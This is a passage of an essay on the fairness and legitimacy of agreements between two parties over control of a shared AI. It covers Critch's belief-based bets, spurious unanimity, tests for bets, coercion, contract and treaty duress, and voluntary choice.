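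But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the odds. If the chance of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. The total is always 30, compared with 40 from sharing. They both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the odds.

An AI that acts many times settles many such bets. The table shows how equal starting weights change if several cakes arrive, all red, and Alice and Bob keep the same odds for each new cake.

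| Red cakes so far | Alice's weight to Bob's | Alice's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9:1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81:1 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 729:1 | 99.9% |

If the fourth cake is green, as Bob predicted, the weights only return to 81:1, so Alice gets that cake too. Bob accepted this possibility at the start because he thought three red cakes in a row had a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

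Critch (2017) admits in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that this is a little counterintuitive. It makes sense for the robot to trust Alice's forecasts more after three red cakes. But the robot also gives more weight to what Alice wants, and predicting colours well does not make her wish for cake more important than Bob's.

Suppose North is 90 percent sure that next year's harvest will be larger than this year's, and South is 90 percent sure that it will be smaller. If North gets to direct the AI after a larger harvest and South after a smaller one, each expects 0.9 × 100 = 90, compared with 50 from a coin toss. Both would therefore rather bet on the harvest, although one of them will still end with 0.

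### Fairness and cooperation

Critch does not recommend that anyone build an AI this way. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI research podcast, Critch called the result "not normative" and described it as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation.

The bets help cooperation because a party will join a shared project only if it expects to do better than it would alone. Suppose North and South are each 90 percent sure of winning a race. Each then values the race at 0.9 × 60 = 54, so both would refuse a coin toss worth 50. But each values the harvest bet at 90, so they could agree to share an AI on those terms instead of racing. Critch studied the problem mainly to help avoid such races.

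This cooperation later harms the party with less accurate beliefs. Critch told Filan that the AI settles a small bet between its principals at every step, and that a badly mistaken principal keeps losing influence. He worried that people might adopt the formula because it looked excellent to all of them, and that some would then suffer badly because their beliefs were wrong. He did not claim to know the right balance. Critch and Russell also note that the scheme works only if the principals still uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. Bob may be much less willing to do that once his weight is 1 against Alice's 729.

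The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still do not want to change their own. Critch thinks this rarely happens. When people seem to disagree persistently, Critch finds that talking longer always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. North and South might find, for example, that South had not seen the latest rainfall figures. Critch would therefore like the parties that govern a powerful AI to have good ways of sharing information, which would prevent some of these bets.

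In an early paper on shared control of AI, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the approach and tested a simple agent in a simple environment. By the 2020 interview, a few researchers in separate groups had taken an interest, but Critch said little follow-up work had appeared.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

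Economists had already noticed the problem with such agreements. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83 percent. Each man is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At 85 percent, he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, which is slightly better than no duel. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and neither would fight.

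The Pareto principle, a standard principle in welfare economics, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too, so it would rank the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues reject this conclusion, since the men agree only because their opposite wishes and contradictory beliefs happen to cancel out. They argue that society cannot justify the duel on the grounds that both men want it, but they do not argue that anyone should stop it.

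Mongin (2015, written in 1997), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on the reasons for doing it. In Mongin's example, a poor country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising fast, and an international organisation will pay for it. Some citizens dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but one of them is wrong about what it will do.

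Mongin argued that the organisation should not treat this unanimous wish as a reason to pay for the bridge. Nor should it conclude that the bridge is a bad idea. The citizens' reasons conflict, so an outsider who has only those reasons to go on cannot decide either way.

The same objection applies to the race. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. If North and South are each 90 percent sure of winning the race, they will agree to race, though at even odds the race is worth only 30 to each. An adviser would be wrong to tell them to race just because they both want to.

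### A test for bets

Dismissing every agreement between people with different beliefs would be too strict, because it would rule out a great deal of ordinary business. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a two-part test. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief that would make the deal attractive to all of them if they shared it, even if none of them actually holds it.

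In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet a dollar each, and each expects to end up with about $1.33. No single probability would give both of them an expected profit, so the bet fails the test.

In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She gives it a 90 percent chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30 percent chance, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit, because he expects 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree even more than Ann and Bill, but both would expect to gain from the deal at Barry's odds, so it passes.

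The cake bet fails the test because no single chance of red makes it better than sharing for both Alice and Bob. It is better for Alice only if the chance is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third. The coin toss for the AI passes because both North and South prefer it to the compromise if North's chance of winning is anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, and they agree that it is 50.

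The harvest bet fails the test when compared with the coin, because no single set of odds could give both parties more than 50, but it passes when compared with the compromise. If North and South both thought the harvest was equally likely to grow or shrink, each would expect 50 from the bet and 40 from the compromise. The test therefore allows them to give up the compromise for the bet, even though neither believes the odds that would justify it. Gilboa and colleagues mention a stricter test, suggested by Gayer, under which everyone must gain by everyone's beliefs. The harvest bet fails this test because, by North's odds, South has only a 10 percent chance of winning and expects 10.

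North and South should therefore use a coin if they want to show that their gamble rests on more than a difference of opinion, especially if they are governments. Gilboa and colleagues are particularly uneasy about bets by institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. The same objection would apply to a government that staked its country's say over the AI on a weather forecast.

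### Letting adults bet on their opinions

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why anyone should stop two investors who know they disagree and still want to bet. Both are adults, both expect to gain, and often nobody can show in advance whose beliefs are wrong. Duffie excludes bets that harm third parties from this argument, so it would not cover a draw that endangers East.

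Gilboa and colleagues would reply that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. A person who prefers apples can trade fruit with one who prefers bananas without either being mistaken, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil.

Duffie doubts that this difference can guide policy, because people's choices do not always reveal whether they stem from beliefs or needs. A farmer may bet on a drought because she thinks one is likely, or because she would need the money more in a dry year. A regulator who saw only the bet could not tell which. This is a serious problem in a market of strangers, but less so for North and South, who can ask each other for their forecasts. Critch warns, however, that parties may misreport their beliefs to gain influence over the AI.

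Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, found another difficulty for anyone who wants to ban bets and allow other trades. They considered a regulator who follows three rules:

- Allow any trade that all its parties want if they share the same beliefs.
- If several separate trades of this kind are acceptable, allow them together.
- If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, allow either of them alone.

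Crès and Tvede proved that a regulator who follows all three rules, each of which sounds harmless, must allow every trade that its parties want, including Ann and Bill's bet. The proof adds two people who need insurance, one with Ann's beliefs and one with Bill's. Ann insures the person who agrees with her, and Bill insures the person who agrees with him. The regulator must allow both trades. But these trades leave all four people in the same position as if Ann had bet with Bill and the other two had insured each other. The regulator has therefore allowed that combination too, and by the third rule must allow the bet alone.

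This is a good argument against judging trades only by everyone's final position. The argument matters less for complaints, which depend on who dealt with whom. If Ann had hidden a reliable forecast from Bill, he could complain about her even if she could have reached the same position by insuring a stranger.

Duffie and Mongin can both be right, because an agreement can be evidence that a deal is good for the people who make it, and it can also give permission. Conflicting beliefs weaken the evidence, since at least one party expects something false, but they weaken the permission much less. Bill knew that Ann disagreed with him and chose to bet against her, so he cannot accuse her of taking his dollar without his consent. South would have no complaint against North just because South's forecast of the harvest proved wrong. But North could not expect outsiders to approve of the bet merely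 because both sides had wanted it.

### What a coin leaves uncertain

Parties who agree to a coin toss know their odds of winning, but they may be wrong about what winning is worth. Suppose North and South both believe that sole control is worth 100. After the toss, the AI turns out to be good at everyday services, which they could easily have shared, and bad at the grand projects that only sole control would allow. Winning is worth only 60, while the compromise would still have been worth 40. The draw was therefore worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 to each party, and both would have refused it if they had known.

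South has a reasonable case for going back to the compromise, because both parties accepted the draw on the same false assumption and would otherwise have chosen the compromise. North deceived nobody, though, and sharing would leave it with 40 instead of the 60 it now has. South's case is strongest if the error is discovered the day after the toss, and weaker if North has spent ten years building its economy around sole control.

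The parties may also be wrong about how the winner will behave. Suppose South wrongly expects North to be generous, so that losing would leave South with 20 instead of 0. South then values the draw at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, when it is really worth 50. The mistake doesn't change South's choice, because 50 is still more than the 40 it would get from the compromise. But if South had modest plans and valued winning at only 70, it would value the draw at 45 with a generous winner and 35 with an indifferent one, so it would accept the draw only because it was wrong about North.

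South has little to complain of if it simply hoped for the best, but it has a much better complaint if North encouraged the hope or knew it was false. Critch gave Filan the example of a guest who agrees to record a podcast, believing that the recording service protects people's privacy. The host knows that it doesn't and that the guest is unaware of this. Later, somebody uses the audio to listen to the guest's neighbours. Unlike Alice and Bob, who each knew what the other believed, the guest did not know there was anything to bet on.

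Parties who agree may still be wrong because each has only part of the evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each assumes that the other probably drew black and concludes that the total is probably one, which is odd. They agree, but they are wrong because the total is two.

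Similarly, North's engineers might have found one fault in the AI and South's engineers another, each harmless alone but dangerous together. Both parties would consider the AI safe, and they would agree on the odds of the draw. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism of the 2004 proposal by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which lets society follow a unanimous preference when everyone agrees on the relevant odds. Even then, people may all prefer an option they would all reject if they pooled their private information.

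North and South should therefore compare their test results before they toss the coin. If one has evidence the other lacks, it may want something in return for sharing it. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in the AI's decisions to get such information.

### Losing and being mistaken

South's complaint could come from a mistake about the terms or only from regret at losing. To distinguish the two, one can imagine that before the toss South had known the fact it now complains about, but not how the coin would fall. If South would still have accepted the draw, it only regrets losing. Otherwise, it made a mistake about the terms.

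South may have no complaint against North over a mistake about the terms, for example if South misread a clear report from North or failed to ask an obvious question. But a mistake still weakens North's claim that South accepted the draw as it really was, most of all when North caused the mistake or knew about it. The parties could also agree in advance on a clause that cancels the draw if it proves to have been badly judged.

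This way of separating regret from mistake works for a coin, because neither party claims to know how it will fall, but not for a bet on beliefs. If someone had told Bob beforehand that the cake was red, he would have refused the bet, but only because he would have known he would lose. If a failed prediction were enough to cancel a bet, no bet on beliefs would bind anyone. Losing also does not show that Bob judged badly, since he had given red a 10 percent chance.

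Bob has a complaint only if he was wrong about something other than the colour. If Alice had secretly seen the cake before she made the bet, he could fairly ask for half the cake, because he had agreed to bet only against a guess. South could make the same complaint if it lost the harvest bet and then learned that North had been using the shared AI to forecast the weather.

But South might have trouble proving it, because once North alone directs the AI, North may also control the records that show what it knew before the draw. Both parties would be wise to leave copies of their forecasts and test results with someone else before they begin.

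## Agreement under threat

South may fully understand the draw and still accept it only because North has made refusal worse. Suppose the compromise is unavailable, so the parties will race if they do not agree. South has an even chance of winning 60 in the race, which is worth 30. North then threatens to sabotage South's laboratory unless South enters a draw that gives it a one-in-four chance of winning 100, worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. The sabotage would cut South's chance of winning the race to one in ten, making the race worth only 0.1 × 60 = 6.

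South gains 19 by accepting, but it is still 5 worse off than before the threat. Without the threat, it would have refused any ticket with less than a 30 percent chance of winning, but now it would accept anything above 6 percent. North expects 75 from this draw, compared with 50 from an even one. A flood that wrecked the laboratory would weaken South's position just as much, but nobody would have caused it to get South's agreement.

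### Threats, offers and baselines

Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply with a demand. An offer is a proposal to make them better off if they comply. The same words can express either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

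To tell them apart, we compare the proposal with a baseline situation. The proposal is a threat if the result that the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. A robber's victim would rather lose her wallet than get hurt, but normally she could keep her wallet and stay unhurt, so the robber is threatening her. South would rather accept than refuse, but refusing now leaves it with 6 instead of 30, so North is threatening South.

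A threat can come with a good deal. If North threatened sabotage but offered a 40 percent ticket, accepting would be worth 40 to South, more than the 30 it had before. Philosophers call this mix of threat and offer a "throffer", and by the same test it is still a threat. South might have held out for even odds if refusing had been safe.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article on coercion shaped most later work, described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This could mean what the recipient can predict or what the recipient is entitled to. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every day for no reason, then promises to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The slave could expect a beating, so the proposal is an offer by the first baseline. But the owner has no right to beat anyone, so it is a threat by the second.

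The two baselines can also disagree about North's proposals.

| What North proposes | Compared with what South could expect | Compared with what South is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| "Enter the draw, or I will sabotage your laboratory." | Threat | Threat |
| After years of sabotage: "Enter the draw, and I will stop." | Offer | Threat |
| After years of giving South free chips: "Enter the draw, or the gifts will end." | Threat | Offer |

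When the baselines conflict, Nozick would use the one the recipient prefers, which makes all three proposals threats. Michael Gorr objected that it is unclear why the recipient's preference should matter only then. But if it always mattered, an electricity company would be threatening its customers whenever it proposed to cut off those who did not pay, since customers would prefer free electricity.

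In the 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer judged threats by entitlement, so a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means violating their rights. This gives better answers about complaints. South should keep its complaint about sabotage even if North has sabotaged it for years, and getting used to free chips does not give South a right to them. An aunt who has paid her nephew's rent for years may stop if he never visits, although she should give him some notice if he signed a lease because she promised to keep paying.

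However, people often disagree about what they are entitled to. Suppose the shared AI runs in a data centre on North's territory, and North says it will disconnect South. South believes its payments bought a permanent half share, so it thinks North is threatening theft. North believes the payments bought ten years of use, which have ended, so it thinks it is only declining to renew. We have to settle who is right about the payments before we can decide whether North has made a threat.

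In another hard case, from David Zimmerman, an employer prevents anyone from building a boat to leave an island, then offers a destitute person there a pittance. The pittance is better than destitution, but Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the person could have done better without the employer's interference. One could reply that the coercion lies in stopping the boats, and that the offer merely exploits it. On either view, if North wrongfully blocked South's supply of chips and then offered it a one-in-ten ticket, North could not defend the deal by pointing out that South had no chips.

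Wertheimer's second condition for coercion is that the recipient of the threat has no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose South could protect its laboratory completely by spending 2 on guards. It could then race for an expected 28, more than the 25 from the draw, so it could hardly say that North had forced it into the draw. It would still have a complaint about the threat, and could ask North to pay for the guards.

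### Threatening to do something permitted

Now suppose the compromise is available and North doesn't threaten sabotage. Instead, North says it will build a rival AI and race unless South accepts a 35 percent lottery ticket. The compromise is worth 40 to South, but North has ruled it out. South accepts the ticket, which is worth 35, because the race is worth only 30. If North would have raced anyway, it was only telling South its plans. But if North would otherwise have settled for the compromise, it has made refusal worse for South to get better terms for itself.

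On one view this is not coercion, because North may build its own AI and South has no right to the compromise. Kiener calls such accounts "moralised", because they count a proposal as coercive only if it is illegitimate. They explain why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces an employee, but one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. If every threat to walk away were coercion, few hard bargains would be binding.

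Blackmail is a problem for this view, because a person may report a crime to the police, yet it seems coercive to threaten to report it unless the criminal joins a medical trial. Some defenders of moralised accounts therefore say that a threat to do something permitted is illegitimate if the act has no proper connection with the demand. By that standard, North may threaten to race, because the agreement is meant to avoid a race, but it may not threaten to publish the medical records of South's president, even if it obtained them honestly.

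On the other view, North's threat can be coercive even if North is entitled to carry it out. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, although the threat is legitimate. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how harmful the recipient considers the alternatives and how much pressure they feel, while Scott Anderson looks at whether one party uses much greater power to constrain another. Neither account depends on whether the threat is wrong, so North's threat might be coercive if the race frightened South enough or if North was far stronger.

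The two views differ less on South's complaint than they seem to. People who hold the second view often accept that coercion in their sense does not by itself show that consent is invalid, and that this also depends on a judgement about the pressure or the alternatives. The gunman was coerced, but he cannot demand his gun back on that ground. So even if North coerced South by threatening to race, South still has to show why North should not have used that pressure.

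South might argue that North has no right to build a rival AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examined a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, assuming that the first to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival state would then see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it. If so, building such an AI would be more like massing troops on a border than opening a competing shop.

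But this argument could also help North defend its sabotage. If nobody may race, South is not entitled to an undisturbed race worth 30, and North might call the sabotage self-defence. That defence would be credible if North gave up its own project and asked South to do the same, but it is much less so when North intends to keep racing and offers to stop the sabotage in return for three quarters of the tickets.

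North may also be bluffing. Racing would be worth 30 to North and the compromise 40, so North would lose 10 by carrying out its threat to race. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson rejects Mitchell Berman's view that a threat is wrong only because the threatened act is wrong. On that view, a bluff might seem no worse than any other lie. Anderson argues that a credible bluff to do harm is likely to be more wrongful, and differently wrongful, than a false warning about harm from another source. North would deceive South if it falsely warned that pirates were planning to attack South's laboratory, but if it falsely threatened to carry out the attack itself, it would also be trying to make South obey.

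### Hobbes on promises made from fear

In chapter XIV of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that promises made from fear are binding unless the law cancels them. A captive who promises his enemy a ransom has made a contract, because he receives his life in return for the money. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one out of fear must keep it too, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. South is in much the same position as the weak prince. It chose the one-in-four ticket because it feared something worse, and there may be no government above North and South whose law could cancel the agreement.

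This view has a practical advantage for victims. If ransom promises never bound anyone, a captor would have less reason to release a captive who promised to pay. South may similarly want to be able to bind itself, since North might otherwise carry out the sabotage. But if such promises always bind, captors have more reason to take captives. North would gain little by threatening South if South could disown the agreement the next day.

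A more basic reply is that a frightened person may still be able to choose, but this does not give whoever caused the fear a right to what was promised. Suppose a man trapped by the tide promises a passing boatman a fair price to row him ashore. He fears for his life as much as the captive does, but he should pay. Hobbes is therefore right that fear alone does not cancel a promise. The captive's case is different because the captor created the danger to obtain the promise.

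Hobbes's theory also makes it unclear how the weak prince's promise could bind. In the next chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that covenants become valid only once a civil power is strong enough to make people keep them. If no such power governs North and South, it is hard to see why South's promise would be valid. If the winner's AI later became that power, it would be enforcing a promise that its owner had extracted.

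### Duress in contract law

In contract law, as in Hobbes, a frightened person can make a real choice. In a 1983 case, the English judge Lord Diplock explained that victims of economic duress may know exactly what they are signing, but can revoke their consent because the other party obtained it through pressure that is illegitimate in law.

In English law, a person who wants to escape a contract for duress must show that the other party applied illegitimate pressure and that this pressure led them to sign. If the pressure was economic, they must also have had no reasonable alternative. Threats of violence or damage to property are clearly illegitimate, so a threat to blow up South's laboratory would qualify. Threats to do something lawful are much harder to challenge.

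The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the travel agency sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one operating them. The airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their arrangement, as it was entitled to do. Facing ruin, the agency signed a new contract that gave up its claims to unpaid commission, the largest for about £1.2 million. The trial judge found that the airline owed most of that commission but had genuinely believed it did not. The Supreme Court upheld the contract.

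Lord Hodge, for the majority, said that English courts had found duress by lawful threats in only two kinds of case. In the first, somebody exploits knowledge of a crime. For example, the House of Lords decided a case in 1866 in which a bank had made a father take on his son's debts by hinting that it would prosecute the son for forgery. In the second, somebody who already faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, and so forces them to drop the claim. A shipowner did this after hiring out a promised ship to another customer. It assured the first customer that it would provide a substitute and pay full compensation, so that customer stopped looking for other ships. When time was short, the owner refused to supply the substitute unless the customer gave up its claims.

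North would be acting like the shipowner if it broke a promise to supply South with computing power, assured South that it would make good the loss, waited until South could no longer find another supplier, and then demanded that South accept a one-in-ten ticket and drop its claims. But merely refusing the compromise would not be duress in English law, even if North were much stronger than South. New Zealand's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2020 to a shareholder with 6.2 percent of a company. He demanded far more than his proportionate share for agreeing to a sale that the other owners badly wanted. The court held that he could pursue his own interest, even ungenerously.

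Lord Burrows agreed with the result in the airline case but would have asked whether the demand was justified. As the UK Supreme Court summarised his test, a demand is unjustified if the threatening party deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe in its own side of the dispute. In the quarrel over the data centre, North's threat to disconnect South would be duress under this test if North knew that South owned half, but not if North honestly believed that South's rights had expired. An honest mistake could still leave South with nothing, so South might have a moral complaint about the result.

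Duress makes a contract voidable, so the victim can cancel it or keep it. If South could wait for the result of the draw, it would keep control of the AI after winning and cancel after losing. If the parties could still hold the race without sabotage after a cancellation, South would expect 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5, compared with 30 before the threat. Lord Diplock's account limits this advantage, because victims lose the right to cancel if they approve the contract after the pressure has stopped. South would have to object as soon as North withdrew its threat, even if that was a week before the draw, but North would have little ground to complain about South waiting if the threat lasted until the draw was over.

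### Pressure between states

If North and South are states, their agreement may be a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, addresses coercion in two articles. Article 51 covers acts or threats against a state's representative, such as a threat to shoot South's negotiator unless she signs. Consent obtained this way has no legal effect. Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself. It voids a treaty obtained by using or threatening force in breach of the legal principles of the United Nations Charter.

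Article 52 contradicts Hobbes's rule for the weak prince whose stronger neighbour threatens an unlawful invasion, but it does not cover every peace treaty that a losing side signs from fear. If a state lawfully defends itself and the defeated attacker accepts its terms, the force behind the treaty did not violate the Charter.

Lawyers generally read Article 52 as not covering economic pressure. Many developing and communist states wanted it covered, but the states drafting the Convention settled for a separate, non-binding declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. Article 52 would therefore not help South if North threatened to stop selling it chips. Technological sabotage is harder to classify. Malware that makes a power station explode does the same damage as a bomb, so there is a strong case for calling it force. Malware that quietly spoils the training of South's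 AI destroys nothing physical, yet it could cut South's chance of winning the race just as much.

The UK Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in a contract case, *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). In 2013 Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia by issuing bonds under English law, and in 2015 it failed to repay them. Ukraine argued that Russia had forced it to borrow by restricting trade and threatening its territory, to keep it from signing an association agreement with the European Union. The majority held that trade restrictions are a normal part of statecraft and could not amount to duress by themselves. Threats of military force could, because such force would almost inevitably involve violence against people and damage to property. The court sent that part of the defence to trial, where the lender's side would have to prove that any such threats did not contribute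 to Ukraine's decision.

Lord Carnwath dissented on the division. He saw the economic and military threats as a single course of action, and thought international law was relevant to whether one state's pressure on another was legitimate. The majority did allow the trial court to consider whether the trade restrictions had made the threats of force more effective. But South could still lose everything to purely economic pressure. A state that depends on imported chips may fear an embargo more than a raid on one laboratory, so the line between force and trade is a poor guide to how free South was to refuse. The line is still useful because states can usually tell which side of it they are on, and because they could make few agreements if every threat to stop trading cancelled them.

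Treaty law and contract law also differ in what happens if the victim wins. A treaty that falls under Article 52 is void, so if South won the lottery with its one-in-four chance, North might try to keep the AI by citing its own threat. It would be perverse to let North benefit from this, and contract law avoids it by letting South choose whether to cancel the agreement. Article 52 makes the treaty void outright because a state still under threat may be too frightened to cancel it.

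### When somebody else makes the threat

Suppose now that North is innocent. A powerful neighbour wants the dispute over the AI settled quickly, and it secretly threatens to bomb South's ports unless South accepts North's next proposal. North offers South a one-in-four chance of winning the lottery, expecting to bargain, and South signs at once.

Neither article of the Vienna Convention specifies who must do the coercing. On a literal reading, Article 52 makes this treaty void even though North did nothing wrong. The Ukraine case doesn't settle how contract law treats threats by a third party, because the lender, on paper an English trust company, was acting for Russia, which had allegedly made the threats. American contract law, as the American Law Institute restates it, gives the innocent other party more protection. A victim of a third party's duress can usually cancel the contract, but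 not if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal.

Both approaches have some moral appeal. South did not freely give up anything, and North should not gain from the neighbour's crime. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has done no wrong but should still return it. But North could not have known about the threat, and may have closed its own laboratory because it trusted South's signature. If South tells North about the threat before the draw, North should release South from the agreement, since going ahead would knowingly take advantage of the threat. South should then help pay to reopen North's laboratory if the neighbour will not.

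If the threat comes to light only after North has won, North can fairly ask not to lose out because of something it knew nothing about. But if North keeps sole control, South bears a total loss, and South did nothing wrong either. North could limit South's loss by holding a new draw at even odds or sharing control, and it could claim its own expenses from the neighbour. Its case for keeping everything is weaker still if it had reason to be suspicious. If South accepted a one-in-four chance of controlling a powerful AI without haggling, North should have wondered why, and it could have asked South in private before the draw.

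## Agreement when refusing would be worse

South may be desperate to agree even if nobody has threatened it. Suppose talks over a compromise have collapsed, leaving only the draw and the race. North makes no threats and dreads the race as much as South does. South enters the draw because the race is worth only 30 to it, and then loses. Although South cannot complain of coercion, because North did nothing to make refusal worse, it can still say that it agreed only because the alternative was terrible.

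### Having no acceptable alternative

Robert Nozick thought that a lack of good options does not make a choice involuntary, as long as the people who limited those options acted within their rights. By this standard, a worker who must take a grim job or starve takes the job voluntarily if nobody has wronged her. *Freedom, Force and Choice* (Olsaretti 1998) argued against defining voluntary choice by rights. Olsaretti later proposed that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative.

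In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays because the desert would kill her, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by a fence that nobody can cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there.

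South resembles Daisy if it enters the draw because it could not accept the race, and Wendy if it has all-or-nothing aims and would have entered even with a compromise on offer. An observer who saw only South's signature could not tell which reason South had for entering.

Because the test depends on people's reasons, it also depends on their beliefs. In another of Colburn's examples, a robber points an empty gun at Hilda, a bank manager, who opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. She does not act voluntarily, although she could safely have refused. Grace, another manager, faces a loaded gun but thinks it is empty, and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily. South would be like Hilda if it entered the draw because it wrongly believed that North had ruled out every compromise.

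Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, so someone who finds everything except champagne unacceptable still drinks champagne voluntarily. Colburn adds that each option must be judged on its own merits. The race is therefore not unacceptable merely because the draw is much better, but it might be unacceptable because it carries an even chance of total loss. The draw carries the same chance, but that does not make South's choice voluntary, since both options may be unacceptable, as they may be for someone who jumps from a burning building.

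Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare the chooser treats as their own. Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve, so he does not take it voluntarily. But suppose he could also make a safe living by growing coca for the drug trade, and refuses on principle. Colburn accepts that Carlos now takes the farm job voluntarily, partly because he deserves praise for it, though there may be other reasons to improve his working conditions. In a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti agrees that beliefs matter but argues that the moral character of an option can make a choice less than voluntary. They might therefore disagree about whether South enters the draw voluntarily if it could race safely but enters because a race would endanger East.

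Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, doubts that the test captures what people mean by "voluntary", since someone who weighs a poor option against worse ones and chooses accordingly seems to choose voluntarily. For people with mixed motives, Olsaretti suggests asking whether they would have made the same choice with an acceptable alternative available. Hyams objects that the answer depends on which alternative one imagines. For example, South would have preferred the draw to a compromise worth 40 but not to one worth 55, and both might be acceptable.

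Other philosophers appeal to what people are entitled to. Michael Otsuka holds that people who face risks have a claim to a reasonably good safe option, and that those who lack one are not responsible for their losses. Hyams answers with Richard Arneson's example of a man who was determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic. When rain spoils the picnic, he cannot blame the lack of an umbrella. Similarly, South cannot blame the lack of a compromise if it would have turned the compromise down anyway.

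### The sleeping passenger

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. The man's staying aboard does not show that he consents to the captain's authority.

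North would be treating South like this passenger if it announced that any country still using the AI on Monday had entered the draw. If South's hospitals run on the AI, South cannot stop using it by Monday, so its continued use would not count as agreement. But if South negotiates the odds and signs, it has done much more than keep using the AI. Hume's example is a good objection to inferring consent from a person's failure to leave, but a weaker one to an explicit agreement.

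Hume thought people should obey even governments they never consented to, because society could not survive otherwise. The passenger should help pump out the ship in a storm, whether or not he agreed to come. South could likewise have good reason to respect the result of the draw, even if its agreement counted for nothing, because a new race would endanger everyone. That danger would give South a reason not to attack North, but no reason to stop asking for a share.

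### Gambles that no sensible person would refuse

Knight (2021) argues in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism* that losers can have a claim even when the alternative was perfectly acceptable. Knight begins with "dominant" gambles, which are better than the alternative in at least one respect and worse in none. In one example, Lucky and Unlucky can each take 100 for certain or a gamble with a 5 percent chance of 100 and a 95 percent chance of 200. The gamble cannot leave them with less than the safe option, so both gamble. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100.

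By Dworkin's definition the difference between them is option luck. Knight argues that egalitarians should remove it anyway:

1. Dworkin imagined two people who live in much the same way until one suddenly goes blind. He gave two reasons for sharing the cost: neither person took a risk that the other declined, and neither needs to face the risk of blindness without compensation in order to live as they prefer.
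2. Lucky and Unlucky also made the same choice, so neither took a risk that the other declined.
3. Even the most cautious person would accept their gamble, so accepting it does not show that they wanted a life with risk in it.
4. So both of Dworkin's reasons for sharing the cost of blindness are also reasons for Lucky to share with Unlucky.
5. No principle can plausibly remove the luck in gambles like this one and leave it in all others.
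6. So egalitarians should remove all luck, good and bad, and give people the expected value of what they chose.

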